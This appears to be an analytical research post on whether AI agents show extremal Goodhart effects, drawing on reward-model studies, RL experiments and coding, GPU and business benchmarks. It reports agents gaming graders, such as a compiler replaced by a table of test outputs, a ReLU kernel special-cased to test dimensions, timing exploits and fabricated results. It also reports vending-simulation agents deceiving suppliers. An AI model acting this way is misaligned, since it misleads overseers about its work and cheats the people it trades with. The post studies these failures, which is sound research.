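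For example, suppose half of an agent's attempts are good, with a goal value of 1, and half are bad, with a value of 0. A grader scores each attempt as its goal value plus an error, which is always at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability (0.1/x)^2.5. A developer keeps only the attempts that score above some minimum.

| Minimum score | Nats of selection | Good attempts among those kept |
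|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.7 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 85% |
| 5 | 9.5 | 64% |
| 10 | 11.4 | 57% |
| 100 | 17.3 | 51% |

Every good attempt scores at least 1.1, while a bad one needs an unusually large error to reach that score. Moderate selection therefore works very well. To score 100, a good attempt needs an error of 99 and a bad one an error of 100. These errors are almost equally improbable, so an attempt's quality hardly affects its chance of scoring 100. With normal errors, the slightly smaller error would be vastly more probable, and nearly all attempts scoring 100 would be good.

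The same rule produces every score in this example, including the extreme ones, so this is regressional Goodhart by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, even though the curve rises and then falls. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that under such errors, keeping less than the top 14%, which is only about 2 nats of selection, may already do harm even when the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.99.

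But independent errors cannot make the attempts that a developer keeps worse on average than unselected ones. Whatever the errors' distribution, a better attempt is always at least as likely as a worse one to reach a given score. In the table, the share of good attempts falls back towards the original 50% but not below it, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang's curve likewise returns to its unoptimized average.

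If optimization leaves the goal worse off than at the start, independent errors cannot be the explanation. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula implies such a loss once KL divergence exceeds four times its value at the peak. If the goal falls from its peak but stays above its starting level, either explanation is possible.

The goal can end up below its starting point only if the errors depend on it. In the example, if errors on good attempts stayed below 1 and only bad attempts received very large errors, every attempt scoring above 2 would be bad. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the goal can fall without limit when worse outcomes have more extreme errors. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyse a case in which the proxy's error tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. Optimizing the proxy then drives the goal towards its minimum. The decline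 is faster when very large errors are rarer, because a large error is then stronger evidence that the goal is low.

The two papers label the independent case differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it "strong" Goodhart because proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the highest scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only when the goal goes to its minimum, and call the independent case "weak".

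A reward model that gives absurdly high scores to certain kinds of bad writing fits the dependent case. It also fits extremal Goodhart, since such writing is rare until somebody optimizes for high scores. Both accounts describe the same failure, the first by the model's errors and the second by the region where they occur. Researchers still disagree about how much of a measured fall comes from such blind spots and how much from large errors that could have landed on any answer.

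Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests that both involve a proxy that is overconfident about its highest scores. An ideal proxy would score each answer at its expected goal value given the available data. In their simplified model, optimizing this proxy harder cannot lower the goal on average, because its scores already account for uncertainty. With heavy-tailed errors, it would treat an extraordinary score as a probable mistake. If the goal value falls as optimization increases, that is therefore evidence of an overconfident proxy, whatever the cause.

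### Why the turn comes in reinforcement learning

The true reward can also fall when the proxy has no random error. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues tested this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using small artificial environments such as grids and branching trees. They chose both the true reward and the proxy, so they could calculate exactly how well an agent did on each. As they increased the optimization pressure, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

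Their explanation is geometric. Each way of behaving is a point in a space with many dimensions, and its coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in the space. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. Once the agent reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along that face to raise the proxy further, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

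A walker wants to go north but has a compass that points north-east. In an open field, following the compass takes the walker north as well as east. If the walker meets a wall that runs east-south-east, following it eastwards still makes some progress in the compass's direction, but takes the walker south.

Garrabrant's circle works similarly. Inside it, higher proxy values go with higher goal values, but at the edge, the proxy can rise further only if the goal falls. In both cases, the harm comes from a limit on what is possible. A developer who saw only ordinary behaviour, far from the limit, would have no reason to expect a conflict.

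This account also explains why the harm often does not occur. Moving along the wall may still increase the true reward, and this is more likely the closer the proxy reward is to the true reward. As optimization continues, the agent meets more walls, and each turn brings a new risk that the true reward will start to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues used the geometry to design a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The agent stops once its progress on the proxy is so slow that some true reward within that angle could be falling. The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but the agent lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

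The result qualifies the argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Someone who knows roughly how good a proxy is can find a safe stopping point, though stopping there gives up much of the possible improvement. But for a goal such as good writing or useful software, nobody has a reliable estimate of the angle between the proxy and the goal.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* also argues that harmful Goodhart effects are plausibly the default under strong optimization, because a proxy's errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. In theory, such harm is possible under broad conditions. But about four fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments showed no decline, even under nearly full optimization of the proxy, which is a reason to doubt that decline is the default. Their results are not a good estimate of how often decline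 would happen in practice, because the share depends on how they sampled their environments and rewards, and the environments were tiny compared with those of a coding agent.

### Who does the optimizing

The evidence for extremal Goodhart in training against learned proxies is fairly good, even if large random errors explain part of it. In experiments with different generations of models, gold scores rise and then fall. A judge's accuracy on ordinary examples can also be a poor predictor of its performance under optimization.

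In the language-model experiments, however, the developers' sampling or training procedure applied the optimization pressure. The language models did not need to know that a reward model existed or to search for outputs that the reward model would score too highly.

Gao and colleagues' comparison of two model sizes supports this distinction. Gold scores for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. If the models had been doing the searching, the more capable one should have exploited the proxy sooner. Gao and colleagues concluded that the larger model did not apply more optimization power to the reward model.

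Raychev and colleagues got different results with reasoning judges. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, peaked after about 130 training steps, while the 4-billion-parameter model took about 320 and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run. They suggest that larger models may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the experiment does not establish this. A larger model may also change more in each step. Even if the suggestion is right, it would only show how quickly training finds a weakness, not that an agent's own choices during a task would push a proxy past its useful range.

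## Whether agents have shown extremal Goodhart

Most graders for coding agents return only pass or fail, which makes extremal Goodhart hard to observe. Seeing the goal rise and then fall as the score increases requires at least three possible scores. With two, one can only compare the programs that pass with those that fail. A fake repair of the login page also doesn't get an extreme score, because honest repairs and other good code routinely get the same one.

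### Extreme scores and unusual programs

A program with an ordinary score can still be very unusual. For example, a "compiler" that only looks up stored answers is unlike anything a programmer would normally write, even if it passes the same tests as a real compiler.

Whether an agent's behavior on software tests counts as extremal Goodhart depends on which of Manheim and Garrabrant's two wordings of the definition one uses. Their opening summary describes selection pushing outcomes into a region "where old relationships no longer hold". Their fuller definition describes worlds in which the proxy takes an extreme value. The basketball example fits both, because Robert Wadlow was extremely tall and also had an unusual medical condition. Software tests may fit only the first.

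A case with a pass-or-fail proxy cannot qualify if the proxy value has to be extreme. The broader wording, which requires only an unusual state of the world, might include a hollow program, meaning one that passes its tests without doing the task. But Manheim and Garrabrant also say that the extremal variant involves selection without intervention, and most hollow programs come from an agent writing code for tests it can see, which is a form of intervention. The broader wording therefore covers fewer agent cases than it first appears to.

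A score that counts passed tests falls between these extremes. A suite of 46 tests has 47 possible scores, so performance on the goal could in principle peak at 40 passes and then decline as more tests pass.

### What a clear observation needs

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make the login page faster and scores the agent by how long a login takes. A login takes 300 milliseconds, of which 200 go to needless database queries and 100 to hashing (scrambling) the password. Programmers make hashing slow on purpose so that a thief who steals the database cannot guess passwords quickly. Removing the queries cuts the login to 100 milliseconds and improves the site, but cutting it to 10 requires weaker hashing, which makes the site less safe.

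Weakening a login page's password hashing to raise its speed score would be extremal Goodhart. The clock is accurate throughout, and the problem remains under Garrabrant's sampling test. If a thousand programmers had written login pages without knowing about the speed score, the very fastest pages would probably be ones with weak hashing.

To recognize such a case in a real agent, one would need:

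- An open-ended proxy, such as speed or profit, or at least one with many levels.
- An independent measure of the goal. More data of the same kind may not be enough. Akhbari reports that agents in the Automated Alignment Researcher project found shortcuts in their datasets, such as giving the most frequent answer to mathematics problems, that also raised scores on held-out data.
- Several levels of effort on the same task, with the same model. Comparing different tasks or models changes too much else.
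- A goal that first rises and then falls. A growing gap between proxy and goal is not enough. If an agent's visible score goes from 60% to 100% while its held-out score goes from 50% to 70%, the gap triples even though the software has improved.
- No tampering with the measure, including code written for particular test inputs, because that would make the failure causal.

Even a curve that meets all five conditions could come from very large random errors, unless the goal ends up below its starting point.

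### Long coding tasks

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 programs from written specifications. The reference versions ranged from about 1,500 lines of code for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while the held-out tests combined them. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group rows, and a held-out test would do both in one query. The specification required these combinations, so a complete program would pass both sets.

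Over about 2,000 runs, nearly all agents came close to a perfect visible score, but their held-out scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and held-out scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

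Nearly all the visible scores were close to the maximum, so the wider gaps on longer tasks mean that held-out performance was lower there. But longer tasks are harder and don't necessarily involve more optimization pressure, so lack of ability could explain much of the trend. Stronger models also had smaller gaps, and we would expect larger ones if strong optimizers were pushing the tests past their useful range.

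The most common serious failure was a program whose features worked separately but not together. One database passed 100% of its visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this failure deliberate. When they added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and held-out scores on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could do the work but had lacked the feedback. On the C compiler task, the same change raised the gap by 25 points, apparently because the combinations were hard to get right. The database's original visible tests missed failures in combined features, but a database that passed more of them was probably still a better database, which is closer to regressional Goodhart than to extremal.

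Zhao and colleagues also found that the gap never disappeared as the search went on, and that the largest gaps often grew. Because they report these results as gaps, we can't tell whether the software itself got worse. The search method had no consistent effect on the gap. Codex had its largest gap when the search always kept the best program so far, while OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had its largest under AIDE's tree search.

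One run on the C compiler task does fit the pattern of extremal Goodhart. Codex first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Another candidate was a 2,900-line table of expected outputs, which Codex had obtained by running the test programs through GCC, an existing compiler. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE, which selected candidates by visible score, kept the table and dropped the compiler.

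Performance on the goal rose and then fell to zero, but the run doesn't meet the last condition because Codex built the table from tests it could see. A compiler written without access to those tests that passed 97% of them would almost certainly compile other programs too. The mechanism is therefore causal, and selection made the failure worse by promoting the exploit over honest work.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a much larger compiler, of 186,000 lines, under human supervision, and developed it against a standard suite of more than 900 C programs until it passed them all. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones. Nearly all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the standard suite never checks. The held-out score somewhat overstates how well the compiler generalized, since half of those tests came from the suite it already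 passed. Still, it handled over 97% of the new combinations of valid features. Here, heavy optimization against a broad set of tests produced a working compiler that failed mainly on behavior the tests didn't cover.

### GPU code and implausible speed-ups

Agents that optimize GPU code are more promising candidates for extremal Goodhart because speed has no obvious upper limit. They write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics hardware, which are usually scored by how many times faster they run than a reference version.

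Agents do get extreme scores. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that some early runs showed speed-ups of more than 1,000 times, and traces them to benchmark software that reused its inputs. However, the size of a speed-up doesn't show whether it is real. The same paper lists a 280-fold speed-up on its smallest input and analyzes what still limits that kernel.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which scores GPU code against the hardware's limits, groups the false speed-ups it found into three types. Some agents moved work to background threads or other places that the timer did not cover. Some exploited the way the benchmark repeats the same operation while timing it, and others manipulated the software environment. In each case the agent interfered with the measurement, so these are grader bugs and causal Goodhart, even if the resulting number is extreme.

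*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found an extreme score with very little selection. It tested seven models on 250 GPU problems and kept the fastest correct answer of five, which applies at most 0.81 nats of selection. On one problem, GPT-5.5 appeared to achieve a 374-fold speed-up. The task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs lay between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. GPT-5.5's kernel checked whether the input had the dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged.

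Hidden tests with negative numbers exposed this kind of shortcut. Four others passed the stricter tests, and the researchers found them by having two language models read the code. They then had models write new kernels without seeing the test inputs or dimensions. None of the shortcuts remained exploitable, as one would expect if the failures were causal Goodhart.

Shortcuts explain only part of the false gains in that benchmark. GPT-5.5's average speed-up was 1.43 under the standard evaluation but 0.88 under the stricter one. Its kernels were therefore slower than the reference on average, although they beat it on 53% of the problems. Much of the drop came from correcting a reference version that ran without a common hardware setting, which had made any kernel that used the setting look fast. This correction alone affected 21.2% of the problems, and the hidden tests alone affected 11.6%.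 A slow reference inflates scores at every level of effort, so this inflation isn't evidence that further optimization does harm.

Weak models can produce these failures as readily as strong ones. *Kevin* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on GPU tasks, where it often just copied the reference code. The copies were probably its only answers that earned any reward, so training reinforced them. The researchers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model, which sometimes rewrote the easy operations and left the computationally heavy ones unchanged. The smaller model seems to have copied because it wasn't capable enough for the task, which suggests that this failure doesn't need a powerful search.

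An earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with *SpecBench* has the design closest to the one required. Agents optimized 43 GPU kernels for up to 100 steps. The proxy was the speed of the kernel by itself, and the goal was the speed of training a whole model that used the kernel. The share of tasks with a proxy gain was higher than the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 points at step 100.

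The study therefore has an open-ended proxy, a separate goal and several levels of effort, but those figures don't show that performance on the goal fell. For example, if the share of tasks with a proxy gain rose from 40% at step 10 to 80% at step 100, and the share with a real gain rose from 13.6% to 22.2%, the difference would grow exactly as reported even though more tasks had a real gain.

Some of the edits resembled weakening the password hashing. For example, an agent could speed up a kernel by turning off gradients, the calculations a model needs in order to learn. The timer would be correct, but the faster kernel would be useless for training. If training speed on the same tasks rose over the early steps and fell over the later ones because of edits like this, it would be a good case of extremal Goodhart. Zhao and colleagues suspect a similar pattern, with most of the legitimate gains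 coming early and exploits later. Showing it would require the actual training speeds at each step, with any tampering counted separately.

The same study included ten algorithm puzzles, where the proxy was the score on some of the test cases and the goal was the score on all of them. In 46.8% of the runs on these puzzles, the proxy score improved but the goal score did not. Selecting solutions by their score on a small set of test cases can produce many such results by chance alone.

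### Research agents and model-based judges

The best evidence against extremal Goodhart comes from research agents. The table gives more results from the Kaggle experiment by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, in which agents either scored themselves or were scored by a fixed evaluation they could not influence. The figures are average leaderboard percentiles, where higher is better.

| Time | Agents scored themselves | Fixed, hidden evaluation |
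|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 24 hours | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| 72 hours | 56.3 | 76.0 |

The left column may show a peak, but the drop of half a point is far smaller than the standard error of about four. The share of runs that won a medal rose from 46.5% to 47.5% over the same period. Bugs and gaming were also possible in these runs.

The experiment in the right column meets every condition except the fall. The agents had a detailed numerical score that they could not tamper with and up to 24 times as long to work, and their results on separate test data kept improving. With the stronger Gemini 3.1 model, the same system went from 71.7 to 81.5 to 83.1.

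However, extremal Goodhart is unlikely to appear in these competitions, because the proxy and the goal are the same measurement on different samples of similar data. A model that does well on one will usually do well on the other. Bertran and colleagues also found little overfitting, but they too assume that the training and validation data come from the same distribution. A harder test would use a different kind of goal from the score, such as whether the finished model is useful to its intended users.

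An agent that writes research papers for a language model to grade would face such a difference. The grader is a learned proxy, like the reward models whose curves turned downwards, and a paper can become more persuasive without becoming more sound. Akhbari lists AI Scientist-v2, which writes machine learning manuscripts, as a system scored partly by a language model.

He also describes an "overfitting tax" on this kind of search, which is much the same as the winner's curse. It gives us reason to expect many rounds of revision to inflate scores, but not to expect a peak. To find a peak, someone would have to save the papers from successive rounds and have experts assess them without seeing the judge's scores.

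Most documented failures of research agents are causal or regressional rather than extremal. Akhbari cites MLR-Bench, a benchmark on which 8 of 10 audited tasks had fabricated or invalid results. Fabricating a result is causal Goodhart, because the agent bypasses the experiment that was supposed to produce it. In the Automated Alignment Researcher project, some agents ran a method with many random seeds and shared only the best result, which is regressional Goodhart. Others worked out hidden labels by submitting different answers and comparing the scores, or ran the tests directly to get the answers, and both are causal. The dataset shortcuts are the best candidates for extremal Goodhart, because a developer could pick a method that relies on one just by choosing high scores. But the evidence doesn't show a point beyond which higher scores were associated with worse methods.

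### Profit in long simulations

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has an agent run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and scores it by its final bank balance, which has no set maximum. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515.

Some of the profit comes from dishonesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average balances of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, each starting from $500. All three deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, Grok concealed duplicate shipments, and Opus 5.5 invented price histories. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5, which averaged $11,182, made up rival bids, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

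If the person wanted these agents to run an honest business, the score left out something that person cared about. The agents did not edit their bank balances, so their deception did not exploit a grader bug, and it was plainly not noise or incompetence. Extremal Goodhart would fit if ordinary trading produced the first several thousand dollars and only deception could produce the rest, but not if the agents lied just as much when profits were low.

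Comparing models does not settle whether agents have shown extremal Goodhart. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less, which suggests a trade-off between good behavior and earnings. But Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol earned about 50% more than Opus 5.5 although both were dishonest. A better test would run one model at several levels of effort and score its honesty separately from its balance. It would also have to establish what the person wanted, since the agents' task was to make as much money as they could.

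In other business tests, agents have not come close to extreme profits. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) found that all the models eventually stagnated. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems come up with businesses and run them in the real world. One business, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503. This loss shows a bad idea or poor management, with no sign that the AI system pursued profit too far.

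### Already here, or waiting for stronger search

Under the broader definition, agents arguably already show extremal Goodhart. An agent considers many programs before it submits one, and this can count as a search even if only one is graded. When it submits a table of answers instead of a compiler, it has reached a region where passing tests no longer indicates working software. The remedy for extremal Goodhart would also have helped in the compiler run, since a developer who settled for 53% would have kept the real compiler.

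*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* applies the extremal label to hollow implementations. But its own definition requires a threshold beyond which more optimization makes the outcome worse, and its examples do not include one. A model produced the ReLU kernel with almost no selection, and similar shortcuts stopped working once the models could not see the test inputs. Calling such cases extremal would suggest that limiting search is the main precaution, when hiding the inputs works better.

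The opposing view is that the predicted form needs stronger search than today's agents carry out. A theoretical result by Marklund and colleagues supports this view: a proxy can be useful to a suitably limited agent and still lead a very capable one to disaster. Agents whose results are still improving may therefore not have reached the point where further optimization makes results worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also allow for this possibility, and warn that real overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power.

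However, the theory doesn't guarantee that true performance will fall for every proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* also points out that the proxy's errors determine whether further optimization merely stops helping or does harm. A developer therefore can't predict from the mathematics alone which will happen with a particular test suite.

In most of the coding cases, the evidence supports causal Goodhart better than extremal Goodhart, because the failures depend on what the agent can see and change. The GPU kernels that lose their gradients and the dishonest vending businesses are harder to classify. In both, the measurement is accurate but leaves out part of the goal, and more optimization could plausibly turn a useful result into a bad one.

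### Varying effort on narrow tasks

If only very strong optimizers show extremal Goodhart, its absence today proves nothing. The prediction can still be tested, because what counts as strong depends on the proxy. A narrow score such as login speed may stop being useful after a few dozen attempts, while a broad set of compiler tests may remain useful through months of work. The reward-model experiments found peaks without an exceptionally powerful model, by using simple proxies and increasing the optimization pressure step by step.

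Researchers could do the same with an agent by asking it to speed up a login page. They would put the timer where the agent can't reach it and vary the test passwords so that it can't store the answers. They would then keep the fastest working page from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, which applies up to 0, 1.4, 3.6 and 5.9 nats of optimization. For each of these pages, they would measure how long a thief with a copy of the database would need to guess the passwords, and ask a security expert whether the site is better overall.

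If the expert's rating rose up to 100 attempts and then dropped below the original page's, random errors unrelated to quality could not explain the drop. To check that the agent had not aimed at the grader, the researchers could repeat the selection on pages that people wrote without knowing about the speed score. If the rating also fell there, that would be strong evidence of extremal Goodhart.

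A flat or rising curve would be harder to interpret. It would show that this much search by this agent had not made the proxy fail. But a harmful design that comes up once in a million attempts would appear in only about 0.1% of experiments with 1,000 attempts, and a more capable agent might find it on the first try.
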